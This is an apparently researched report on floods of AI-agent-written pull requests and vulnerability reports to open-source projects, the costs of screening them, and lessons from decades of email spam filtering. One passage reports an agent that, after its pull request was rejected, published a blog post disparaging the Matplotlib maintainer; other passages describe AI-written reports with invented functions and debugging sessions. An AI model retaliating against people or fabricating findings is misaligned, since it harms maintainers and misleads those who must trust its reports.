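# Using AI Agents to Screen Floods of Agent-Generated Submissions: Costs, Escalation and Possible Equilibria

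## Agent floods and the people who must judge them

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, use and change, and most projects let strangers propose improvements. Somebody, often a volunteer, has to judge those proposals. AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction, can now write proposals faster than anyone can read them. Journal editors and forum moderators have begun to face the same problem. In this report, an agent flood means that agent-generated submissions arrive faster than the people who receive them can judge them. Some of those people now respond by using agents of their own. We begin with open source because most of what happens there leaves a public record.

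### From submission to merge

For example, a library that other programs use to read dates might misread one format. A user who notices this files an issue, which is a public note about the bug, then copies the code, fixes it and opens a pull request, which shows the proposed change line by line and describes what it does. The user is the sender, and the receivers are the project's maintainers, who have the right to change its code. One of them does the triage, deciding whether the request deserves attention, how soon and from whom. If it does, a maintainer reads the change and asks questions, the sender revises it, and the maintainer either merges it into the project or closes the request.

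Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, note that maintainers look for errors but also ask whether a contribution suits the project's conventions and design, and that the sender's reputation and responsiveness affect the outcome. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, list five roles that a pull request plays. The two that matter most when the sender is a stranger are letting someone without the right to change the code propose a change, and recording who is responsible for it.

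An agent can do all of the sender's work. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests that agents had written by August 2025. In its example, GitHub's Copilot agent took on an issue, wrote the patch and opened the pull request with a detailed description. When a human reviewer commented, the agent made a further change and replied. Sometimes it is hard to find any person behind a submission. Axios, in *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, reported that Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected an agent's submission because the project did not accept work from agents. The agent then reportedly published a blog post disparaging him, and apologised the next day.

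The receiver can delegate work to an agent too. A screening agent sorts, tests, answers or rejects each pull request before a person looks at it.

### What effort used to do

For most of the history of open source, nobody needed such a thing, because contributing was hard work. Ashley Wolf, who directs open-source programs at the code-hosting platform GitHub, traces that history in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (February 2026). When projects ran on mailing lists, contributors had to subscribe, learn how the group worked, format a patch correctly and argue for it. This work did not guarantee good code, but it meant that most contributors had engaged with the project. It also kept people out. Pull requests, and labels that pointed beginners to easy tasks, deliberately lowered the barrier, and communities grew. An agent can now do the whole job in seconds.

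Effort used to limit how much any one person could send, and it gave the receiver evidence about the sender. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the data query engine Apache DataFusion, writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026) that maintainers used to owe a review to anyone who had shown commitment by learning the project, its programming language and its procedures. The developer Frank Wiles calls the old level of effort "a natural gating mechanism" in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* (2026). In a policy that Treude and Baltes quote, the maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, blame agents for removing the "effort-based backpressure" on poor contributions. Backpressure is the resistance that slows a source when the receiving end is full.

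Poor contributions are much older than agents. GitHub points out that Mozilla and GNOME built formal triage systems because most incoming bug reports needed filtering, and automated scanners were sending maintainers waves of reports long before generative AI. But maintainers have lost a quick way to guess a contribution's quality. A long description and a full set of tests used to mean that somebody had spent hours on the problem. Lamb, in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), now sees both attached to changes that give little idea of what problem they solve.

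Reviewers used to be able to find out whether senders understood their own changes by asking them to explain. But when Lamb comments on a submission, what looks like an unedited AI reply often arrives within minutes. Li and colleagues present this kind of exchange as collaboration, though it can feel quite different to the reviewer.

### How large the floods are

GitHub has the broadest data on agent submissions. Agents opened 17 million pull requests there in March 2026, according to an interview with Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, on the podcast *AI & I*. Treude and Baltes repeat a figure of more than 17 million a month, which was still in circulation in June but already out of date. For September, GitHub counted 110 million, about six times March's number, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents' share of all pull requests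 on the platform rose from 17% in March to more than 40% in September. These counts come from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's annual activity report.

GitHub treats the agent share as a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects, as Rojas notes in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026). If 110 million is a little over 40% of the total, then pull requests with no detected agent also rose, from roughly 90 million in March to perhaps 150 million in September. People are unlikely to have written all of those unaided, which also suggests that the true share is higher.

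Accepted work has grown too. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) put the monthly figure for 2025 at 43.2 million, and GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that it had passed 90 million by June 2026. The total for the twelve months to September 2026 was 1.3 billion, or about 108 million a month.

These numbers do not measure what strangers send to volunteers. They generally include private repositories, where employees use agents on their employer's code, and a merged pull request is one that somebody wanted. A flood is visible only in individual projects. Lamb writes that DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and the number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened twelve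 pull requests in under three hours.

Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular and mature projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", their term for low-value AI-generated material. They found 1,786 through July 2026, in only 76 projects. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and then levelled off. Two projects, the Click toolkit for command-line programs and Hugging Face's Transformers library, account for 42% of the total.

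That is a small number next to 110 million, partly because the search caught a pull request only if somebody had put a word such as "slop" in its title or in a label. It missed requests that maintainers simply closed. Still, the concentration is probably real. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey which also found that slop burdens the largest projects most, and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern. The 1,786 requests came from 1,074 people. The most prolific had sent 52, but the typical person had sent only one, so most of the flood in this sample came from many people who each sent very little.

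### What changed in 2025

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate whether projects receive more requests than they otherwise would have, which counts of flagged requests cannot show. (A DDoS, or distributed denial-of-service attack, knocks out a server by sending it more traffic than it can handle.) The study covers 294 widely used projects from a directory of projects that welcome beginners, with 1,224,374 pull requests and 822,133 issues from January 2023 to December 2025. It fits a statistical model, a Bayesian structural time series, to the weekly activity of 2023 and 2024, then projects that activity through 2025 as though the surge in AI-assisted contributions had never come. The estimated effect is the gap between the projection and the actual figures.

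| Change in 2025 against the projection | All contributors | Recurring contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | +6.80% | +6.91% | +5.84% |
| Share of pull requests merged | −1.06% | −3.45% | −18.18% |
| Issues opened | −8.12% | −12.40% | +4.00% (not significant) |
| Share of issues completed | −3.40% | −8.09% | −10.30% |

The rise in volume comes to about 520 extra pull requests a week, or fewer than two per project on average, but it is uneven. In Kibana, Elastic's data-display tool, the weekly average rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That increase of 181 equals about a third of the 520, although the model would have projected some of it anyway. Nearly all of the extra requests came from recurring contributors, while one-time contributors added only about 25 a week.

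The strongest result is that the merge rate for those one-time contributors fell by nine percentage points, which implies a drop from about one half to about two fifths. Time spent writing or reviewing their pull requests had become noticeably less likely to lead to a merge. The overall fall of 1.06% is harder to interpret because it is smaller than the fall in either group, even though every contributor belongs to one of the two. Afroz and colleagues fitted a separate projection to each series, which may explain the mismatch but makes the 1.06% figure weak evidence.

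Afroz and colleagues expected the number of issues to rise, but it fell and rebounded only towards the end of the year. They also ran a placebo test, in which they set the date of the change to January 2024 and checked whether an effect still appeared. There was no effect for pull requests, but there was one for issues. Issue-filing habits were therefore already changing before 2025, which makes the lower half of the table poor evidence about AI.

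A cutoff at the turn of a calendar year cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed in 2025, such as the growth of GitHub itself, or show when in the year the change began. Afroz and colleagues also had no projects unaffected by AI for comparison and no way to see who was using it. Their estimate is probably too low for present purposes, because they removed accounts marked as bots, which excludes agents posting under their own labelled accounts, and because their data end in December 2025, before the sixfold rise that GitHub counted between March and September 2026.

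Some evidence, however, suggests that the quality of contributions is improving. aiworld.eu's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports that, across a million repositories of critical open-source software, the share of contributions with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026, while rejections fell relative to acceptances. This need not contradict Afroz and colleagues, since maintainers also use agents and tend to accept their own work. But de Icaza, in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), reports better work from outsiders too. About 80% of pull requests to SwiftTerm, de Icaza's terminal library, now involve AI, and over the past year the fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right.

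Better submissions would not end the floods, though, because maintainers have to read good pull requests as well as bad ones. A maintainer with 500 open pull requests is behind, regardless of their quality.

### Who is sending

Well-meaning people are probably the largest group. GitHub says most contributions come in good faith, though it has an interest in thinking so. Wiles, who writes on the maintainers' side, also believes that people are mostly trying to help, even as they overwhelm the maintainers. But people can sincerely hope to be useful and still put in little effort. Lamb is almost certain that most of DataFusion's new pull requests came from short prompts with little or no human checking.

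Other senders want a reward or a public record. Some projects pay bounties for reports of security flaws, though the data-transfer tool curl stopped after a flood of AI-written reports. A GitHub profile also displays its owner's contributions, where employers can see them. Maintainers complained of people farming contributions for their résumés in a hard job market, in forum threads and mailing lists that Afroz and colleagues read. Lamb found accounts with more than 500 pull requests, which fits that description but doesn't prove the motive.

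One forum user in the material of Afroz and colleagues suspected that some people build realistic GitHub profiles so they can later slip malicious code into widely used software. Evidence of attackers in today's agent floods is thin, but misplaced trust is still a real danger. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, notes that the malicious releases in two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from developer accounts that projects already trusted. An attacker who wants that kind of trust has reason to send good work first, and a screen that looks only for bad work will let it through.

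Most floods include all of these people, and a maintainer cannot sort a queue by motive. One student may want both to fix a bug and to have something to show an employer. A defence that stops one group may not stop another. Ending a bounty does not deter people who only want to help, and making newcomers wait barely hinders an attacker with months to spare.

Some maintainers no longer try to read every submission themselves. According to MacManus's *PRs NOT Welcome* (2026), Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests by late June 2026, and its team put agents to work on the backlog. Typically, a group of agents triages a request, reproduces the bug, writes or repairs the fix and reviews it, and a person decides whether to merge it. Two other projects, Flue and tldraw, refuse outside pull requests and have their own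 agents write the changes.

Until now, the slow step has been human reading. Once an agent does the first reading, a sender's agent can try again any number of times without tiring a human reader. The queue may then shrink, or both sides may just run more agents.

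## What it costs to send and what it costs to check

Whether queues shrink or both sides just run more agents depends largely on the cost asymmetry, the gap between what a submission costs to make and what it costs to judge. Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl, quotes an estimate of both costs in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), his slides for an October talk. An AI scan of a company's 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about nine cents per finding. If an engineer spent 30 minutes on each, checking them would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding. The estimate comes from Contrast Security, which sells security software, and the 30 minutes is an assumption. But even at three minutes each, the checking would cost forty times as much as the scan.

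### When it pays to send

A sender who weighs costs against benefits will submit when

*p × R > c*

Here *p* is the chance that the receiver accepts the submission, *R* is what acceptance is worth to the sender, and *c* is the cost of making the submission.

curl paid bounties for security reports from 2019 until January 2026, so its records give real values for *p* and *R*. Stenberg's blog post *curl bug-bounty stats* counts 477 reports, of which the project confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities, with an average award of $1,220. The awards come to about $177 per report submitted. Somebody who values a day's work at $400 and spends a day on each report breaks even only if about a third of them succeed. If an agent can write a report for a dollar, one success in a thousand is enough to break even.

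The decision to send depends on the sender's estimate of the chance of success, which may be far from the real one. Stenberg said in a FOSDEM talk that many people sincerely expect a chatbot to find a security problem if they ask for one (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). They will send the result even when its real chance of success is close to zero.

The reward need not be money either. *AISLE Discovers 6 CVEs in curl* (AISLE, 2026) advertises the company's security analyser by saying it found more than twice as many curl vulnerabilities as the nearest AI rival. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.) A company can use that count to win customers whether or not curl pays for the reports.

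### What it costs to find something worthwhile

The average time a receiver spends to find one worthwhile submission is the time it takes to judge a submission divided by the share that are worthwhile. Suppose 1,000 submissions arrive, 5% of them are worthwhile, and each takes 30 minutes to judge. A receiver who reads them all spends 500 hours to find 50 worthwhile submissions, or 10 hours for each one.

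Now suppose a screening agent looks at them first and passes 90% of the good submissions and 10% of the bad. It lets through 45 good ones and 95 bad ones (false passes), and reading these 140 takes 70 hours. It also rejects five good submissions (false rejections), which nobody will read.

But junk is easy to make. If the bad submissions grow tenfold, from 950 to 9,500, then 950 of them pass the screen along with the 45 good ones. The maintainers again need almost 500 hours to read the 995 that pass. This screen is nine times as likely to pass a good submission as a bad one, so a ninefold rise in junk cancels its benefit. After a tenfold rise, finding each good submission takes 11 hours, slightly more than it did before there was a screen. Removing the screen would still be a mistake, since reading everything would now take 4,775 hours.

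The screen helps much less if 80% of the original 1,000 submissions are worthwhile. It passes 720 good ones and 20 bad ones, so the maintainers still have 740 to read and save only 26% of their time. They also lose 80 good submissions instead of five.

| Situation | Submissions sent | Left to read | Hours of reading | Good ones lost | Hours per good one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% worthwhile, no screen | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 10 |
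| 5% worthwhile, screen | 1,000 | 140 | 70 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Ten times the junk, screen | 9,550 | 995 | 498 | 5 | 11.1 |
| 80% worthwhile, no screen | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 80% worthwhile, screen | 1,000 | 740 | 370 | 80 | 0.51 |

The receiver also pays to screen every submission, including those the screen rejects. At a dollar per submission, the first flood costs $1,000 to screen, or $22 for each good submission found. After the tenfold rise, screening costs $9,550, or $212 for each good submission found. When 5% of submissions are worthwhile, the screen saves 26 minutes of reading per submission, so even a quite expensive screen can pay for itself. When 80% are worthwhile, it saves less than eight minutes per submission, before counting the loss of good submissions it rejects.

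So far the example covers only the time spent judging submissions. A maintainer who accepts a bug report must also fix the bug, which might take another hour. With the screen in place, the 5% flood would then need 45 hours of fixing and the 80% flood would need 720, nearly twice as long as it takes to read. A screen can reduce that time only by rejecting good submissions. It can help against junk, but a flood of good work requires more people or more agents to act on it. curl has had both kinds of flood within two years.

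### The junk flood at curl

The bounty did what Stenberg wanted for its first five years. He recalls in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that more than 15% of reports in that period were genuine vulnerabilities. That share fell below 5% in 2025. Over its whole life, the programme paid a little over $100,000 for 87 genuine vulnerabilities.

In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), Stenberg wrote that curl's seven-person security team was receiving about two reports a week. Each report occupied three or four members for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. If 15% of reports are genuine, finding one vulnerability would take 10 to 80 person-hours. If 5% are, it would take 30 to 240. Some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

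About a fifth of the reports were recognisable AI slop, so a perfect slop filter would have raised the genuine share only from 5% to about 6%. Stenberg called much of the rest "human slop", though he suspected that AI had often misled the humans. Even the obvious fakes took time to check. Brockmeier recounts a May 2025 report that described an attack using HTTP/3, a web protocol, and included a demonstration and debugging output. The function it blamed did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was made up.

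Stenberg tried to penalize people who sent bad reports. If rejection carries a penalty *F*, sending a report is worthwhile only when *p × R* exceeds *c* + (1 − *p*) × *F*. A large penalty would deter careless senders but have little effect on those who are nearly always right. However, curl had no way to impose one. Stenberg required reporters to declare any use of AI on a form, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. Banned users could open new accounts. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowers a user's reputation when a project dismisses a report, but this doesn't deter newcomers, who have no reputation to lose.

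Public ridicule worked somewhat better, probably because it affected a person and not just an account. It could also do harm. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026) mentions one sender who said the ridicule had ruined their professional life. After a long talk with this person, Stenberg said that such senders are often ordinary people who have been misled, but he still defended ridiculing them publicly.

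By the end of 2025, curl's security team was gaining very little from the time it spent checking reports. Twelve reports arrived through HackerOne in one week of December, and the team confirmed none of them, according to the 20 December 2025 issue of *Daniel's week*, Stenberg's newsletter. In January, seven arrived within sixteen hours, and although some described real bugs, none described a vulnerability. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed the reward for encouraging people to invent problems.

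### What happened when the money stopped

Reports fell in February, but curl had also moved them from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. In the newsletter of 12 February 2026, Stenberg said he could not tell which change was responsible, and some slop had already arrived through GitHub. GitHub's private reporting system worked poorly for the team, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty.

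Then reports started coming in again, and they were better. By late April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the team was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities. Slop was no longer a problem. In May, he put the rate in *The pressure* at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Around the third week of October, about ten a day arrived for several days, according to the newsletter of 24 October 2026.

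Submissions rose even though the reward fell, which is consistent with the sender's condition because its other two terms also changed. Better models made reports more likely to be right and less work to produce. When a reader asked what curl had done to improve its reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered that the project had changed nothing and the tools had changed. The rebound shows that cash rewards were not necessary for a flood. Credit, publicity or the wish to help was evidently enough for many senders once a report took so little work.

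It is harder to say whether the bounty caused the earlier junk. Stenberg thought it was a large part of the explanation, but HackerOne's figures make that doubtful. Other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as those for Ruby, Node and Rails, saw flat or slightly falling volumes while curl's rose sharply. An audience member at FOSDEM also said their project had seen security reports rise by 600% without ever paying a bounty.

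Better tools seem to explain most of the improvement in the spring. Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects were seeing the same trend, and people from 27 of them, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, said they were. He called the poll unscientific, but it is unlikely that all those projects had just cancelled a bounty.

Better models do not get rid of junk everywhere. In October 2026, months after curl's slop had dried up, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its paid open-source programme. Keverenge (2026) writes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that automated submissions had risen sharply and that Google considered many of them invalid, although the senders had access to the same improved tools as curl's reporters. A cash reward may keep attracting people who send whatever their agent produces.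 Google may also attract more of them because it is a famous company with many products.

curl's history is therefore only a weak test of the condition. It is one project, and within about two months it dropped the money, changed platforms twice and met a new generation of tools. A better test would follow similar projects over the same months, some of which kept their bounties while others dropped them. On the present evidence, the bounty probably drew some of the junk, but ending it seems to have mattered less than the change in the models.

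### When the reports are mostly right

The share of curl's reports that count as "worthwhile" depends heavily on whether the term includes ordinary bugs. During 2026 about 15% of reports described a vulnerability and about 43% described a real bug that was not a vulnerability, so about 58% identified something that needed fixing.

*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) shows an even wider gap. OSS-Scanner is an Anthropic service that uses AI to look for security flaws in important open-source projects. curl joined voluntarily, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. The screen in the worked example would save about 80% of the reading if only vulnerabilities count as worthwhile (11% of the findings),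 but only about 17% if any real bug counts (91%).

A screen that picked out the vulnerabilities would be useful, but AI tools have been weakest at making that distinction. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model produced a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the security team cut the list to one after several hours' work. Such mistakes can also create work for other people, because curl runs on some thirty billion installations and security teams around the world have to check and update theirs whenever a CVE is published.

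Good reports also take longer to judge than bad ones. According to Stenberg's October slides, each report needs hours to days of assessment, although the fix is usually quick. For a real vulnerability, somebody must also work out when the flaw entered the code and write a public advisory. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 16 October 2026, the October release came with 24 CVEs, and copying fixes into three older versions took 55 patches. In May the team had projected 55 CVEs for the whole year. By mid-September it had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting, according to his newsletter of 18 September 2026.

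The curl project cannot easily ignore the reports. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg argues that a real vulnerability endangers users no matter who or what found it. He and some colleagues also sell support for curl, so they owe their customers secure releases. The project cannot simply dismiss minor flaws either, because reporters can appeal through the CVE system.

curl's responses since the spring have mostly been about capacity. In July the team took no vulnerability reports at all, except from customers with support contracts. Stenberg calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). The maintainers rested and returned to neglected features, and no emergency arose. But a pause only postpones the work.

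Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026) concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this does not reduce the work per report. He hopes to spread the work over more people, though attackers will have slightly more time to exploit minor flaws. The project has also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

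Curl seems to be getting more help. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 21 November, the project had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, and volunteers were picking up the newly public bugs and proposing fixes. Many of them use AI, so agents are adding to curl's capacity as well as its workload, though Stenberg now spends more of his time reviewing what the newcomers send. His 5 December newsletter mentioned 25 more findings from OSS-Scanner, all of low severity, which the team put off until after the next release.

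Miguel de Icaza has had a better experience with SwiftTerm. De Icaza recalls finding, early on, a copy of the project in which somebody had set an agent to fix every open issue, but the results were not worth merging. De Icaza is now grateful for AI-assisted patches, which have largely replaced bug reports that somebody else had to find time to fix.

Two differences from curl probably explain much of this. A pull request arrives with an attempted repair, so accepting it takes less work. De Icaza also treats each one as evidence that a real user ran into a problem. Many of curl's reports describe sequences of options that nobody is likely to use, so even correct ones can help almost no one. SwiftTerm is also a much smaller project, and de Icaza admits that reviewing at this standard is hard for projects whose few maintainers are already overworked.

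De Icaza still pays to screen patches. Before reading a patch line by line, de Icaza runs it through two AI reviewers, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. They find design flaws and rare side effects that would take hours to trace by hand. In the worked example's terms, they make each good submission quicker to judge and repair, which is more useful than a pass or fail when most submissions are roughly right. If a sender disappears after proposing an important fix, de Icaza can finish it alone.

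De Icaza has also had a submission screened out. Godot, a large project that makes a game engine, rejected a small fix because de Icaza had openly described using AI to make it, although the fix had already worked in de Icaza's own products. Like curl's disclosure form, Godot's rule was harder on a sender who disclosed AI use than on one who hid it. The fix was one of some 60 to 80 improvements that de Icaza's team has made to its private copy of Godot, and the team now finds it easier to keep such work there than to argue over the rules. Godot's reviewers had less to read, but its other users may never get the fixes.

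## What decades of email spam filtering showed

Email providers have filtered spam for about thirty years and have blocked some useful mail in the process. *The Economics of Spam* (2012), by Justin Rao and David Reiley, economists who had both worked at Yahoo, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers about $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, so each dollar of their revenue cost other people about $100.

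A single spam email earned very little. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich and colleagues diverted part of a large spam campaign to a harmless copy of the online pharmacy it advertised. Nearly 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases, worth about $2,700 in all. In the sender's condition, *p* was about one in 12 million and *R* about $100, so a cost of even a thousandth of a cent per email would have made the campaign unprofitable.

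### Moves and countermoves

In the 1990s, many mail servers would forward a message for anyone. A spammer could give one of these open relays a single message and a long list of recipients, and it would deliver the mail at the relay owner's expense. Administrators could close a relay by changing a setting, and other servers began to refuse mail from relays that stayed open, but spammers only had to find another relay. Fawcett recalls in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that a large number of open relays came online in Asia in 2002, mostly in Korea and China, and spam surged worldwide. Some internet providers briefly blocked all email from certain Asian countries, including legitimate mail.

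Other filters checked the wording. Early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which an email program could search for. When spammers changed the subject lines, filters searched the body for words such as "viagra". Bayesian filters learned from mail that people had sorted. They calculated how much more often each word appeared in spam than in other mail, then combined these figures for the words in a new message to estimate the probability that it was spam.

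Spammers responded by writing "v.ia.g.ra", or by hiding invisible code in the middle of a word so that human readers saw the whole word but filters did not. Filters began to strip out these additions and count them as further evidence of spam. Spammers then padded their messages with ordinary words to lower the spam probability that filters calculated, and later put the whole advertisement in a picture. Reading a picture took far more computing than reading text, and spammers added specks and wavy lines to make it harder still. All of this was easy to automate, but it made the advertisements look worse, and the main cost to spammers was probably lost sales.

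The picture trick is still in use. Blackmailers used to scramble the text of the cryptocurrency address where they wanted the ransom sent, and in 2025 they began putting it in a QR code instead, according to Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing reports*. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026* (2026) counts 18.7 million phishing emails with QR codes in March 2026 and 8.3 million in June. (Phishing messages try to trick people into giving up passwords or money.)

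Webmail providers also let users mark messages as "spam" or "not spam". The "spam" button cost the provider almost nothing, and a few early complaints could stop the rest of a mailing. The "not spam" button let people rescue mail that the filter had wrongly caught, so spammers opened accounts, included them in their mailings and voted "not spam". Some were sleeper accounts, which looked like those of ordinary users until the spammer needed them. Providers had to check each voter's record before trusting the vote, and spammers had to spend time building up records, as a would-be attacker does when building a good reputation on GitHub.

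Filters used less computing power when they ignored the message and checked only the address of the server that sent it. In 2011, Yahoo rejected 80% of incoming mail using blacklists of addresses known for spam. Blacklisted spammers needed a new address, and so did any honest senders who shared a server with them.

Spammers got as many internet addresses as they needed from botnets, which are networks of ordinary people's computers infected with malicious software. Each computer had its own address, and its owner unknowingly paid for the electricity and the connection, while the spammer paid rent to whoever controlled the botnet. Providers responded by blocking whole ranges of home internet addresses, which also made it difficult for hobbyists to run their own mail servers.

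Spammers also sent mail from free webmail accounts, since few providers were willing to block everything from Yahoo or Gmail. To stop software from opening accounts in bulk, the webmail companies added CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as distorted letters that people could read but programs could not. Spammers then paid people to solve them. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama et al., 2010) found services charging about $1 per thousand puzzles. If each puzzle takes an honest user ten seconds, a thousand of them take almost three hours in total.

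A price of $1 per thousand solved CAPTCHAs could still matter to a spammer. If the provider closes each account after 100 messages, sending a million messages requires 10,000 accounts and $10 of CAPTCHA solving. The campaign that Kanich and colleagues studied earned less than $8 per million messages. Without a limit on messages per account, the spammer would have paid almost nothing for CAPTCHAs.

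Criminals now use CAPTCHAs too, putting them in front of phishing pages so that security software cannot read the pages. Microsoft counted almost 12 million such attacks in March 2026, but only 2.2 million in June.

### The cost of losing good mail

A filter that estimates the probability that a message is spam still needs a threshold for rejecting it. If losing a good message is *k* times as bad as letting a spam message through, the filter should reject only when the probability exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). Fawcett suggests a *k* of 10, which gives a threshold of 91%. One early filter used a threshold of 99.9%, which corresponds to a *k* of 999.

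The chief technology officer of Brightmail, a spam-filtering company, argued that even a few false rejections defeat the purpose of a filter. Once people know that it sometimes blocks legitimate mail, they start checking the spam folder and end up reading the spam again. Similarly, a maintainer who doesn't trust a screening agent's rejections ends up reading the rejected submissions.

The right decision also depends on the share of incoming mail that is spam. In one month-long trial that Fawcett describes, spam made up 32% of a person's mail on one day and 90% on another. A message whose wording is ten times as common in spam as in good mail would be 82% likely to be spam at the lower rate and 99% likely at the higher one. With a threshold of 91%, the filter should deliver it in the first case and reject it in the second. A screen for curl's vulnerability reports would have needed a similar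 adjustment in 2026, when the share of reports describing genuine vulnerabilities roughly tripled within months.

### The game between sender and filter

Researchers call this contest adversarial classification and treat it as a game. The receiver sets a rule for sorting messages, the sender alters messages to pass it, and the receiver revises the rule. Altering messages takes effort or makes them less persuasive. Domingos (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, points out that ordinary machine learning assumes the data do not change in response to the filter. In practice, filters could get worse soon after release, and the only remedy at the time was to keep rebuilding them by hand. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that earlier versions of the game gave the sender perfect knowledge of the filter, and they studied how a sender without that knowledge might work out the rule.

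Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) look for the equilibrium of such a game in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*. The receiver does not know whether a sender is honest or an attacker. Honest senders behave in a fixed way, while an attacker chooses among several patterns of behaviour, some more rewarding than others, and incurs a penalty if detected. The receiver loses whatever the attacker gains, and loses more for every honest sender it flags by mistake.

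Suppose an app store has two honest apps for every malicious one. A malicious app earns 2 if it shows few ads, 5 if it shows a moderate number and 8 if it shows many. If the store removes it, its owner loses 10 in future earnings. Removing an honest app by mistake costs the store 10. Of the honest apps, 60% show few ads, 30% a moderate number and 10% many.

| The store's rule | Best choice for a malicious app | Its net gain | Honest apps removed | Store's loss per malicious app |
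|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | Many ads | 8 | 0% | 8 |
| Remove apps with many ads | Moderate | 5 | 10% | 7 |
| Remove apps with moderate or many ads | Few | 2 | 40% | 10 |
| Remove 30% of apps with moderate ads and 60% of those with many | Any of the three | 2 | 15% | 5 |

None of the first three rules can last. If the store removes every app with moderate or many advertisements, developers of malicious apps switch to showing few. The store then removes only honest apps, so it has a reason to relax the rule, which would give the malicious developers a reason to switch back.

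The random rule in the last row is stable. A malicious app earns 2 on average however many advertisements it shows, since 5 − 0.3 × 10 and 8 − 0.6 × 10 both equal 2. The store also has no reason to change its rule if 20% of malicious apps show few advertisements, 60% show a moderate number and 20% show many. The two groups from which the store sometimes removes apps then each contain as many honest apps as malicious ones, so the loss from removing more honest apps would equal the gain from removing more malicious ones.

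Dritsoula and colleagues prove that, in equilibrium, the receiver generally chooses at random among thresholds, so the patterns that benefit an attacker most also carry the highest risk of detection. The attacker mimics honest behaviour, but only among those patterns. In the example, malicious and honest apps are both three times as likely to show a moderate number of advertisements as to show many.

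This result depends on strong assumptions. Both sides know each other's payoffs and how honest senders behave, and each moves only once. The model also assumes that an attacker keeps the reward after being caught, which is reasonable for an app that has already made money but not for a spam email that the filter blocks. Dritsoula and colleagues say that their model does not cover ordinary spam filtering.

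*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) removes that restriction and also lets the receiver be unsure what the attacker wants. Both sides still have to randomise. However, the share of messages that are attacks remains fixed, so the game cannot show how much people will send, which can increase when filters improve.

A maintainer would find it hard to justify rejecting an honest contributor at random. Random extra checks would be easier to defend and would also make it harder to write submissions that only just pass a known rule.

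### Spam after language models

Spam made up 44.99% of the world's email in 2025, according to Kaspersky, which sells security software. That was 2.28 percentage points less than in 2024, although the share rose above half in November and December. Wang (2025) reports in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* that researchers from two universities and the security company Barracuda found AI-generated text in more than 51% of spam.

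Spam's share of email might have risen more if writing had been what limited spammers. Part of the reason it did not is probably that providers reject so much mail because of where it comes from, which better wording does not change.

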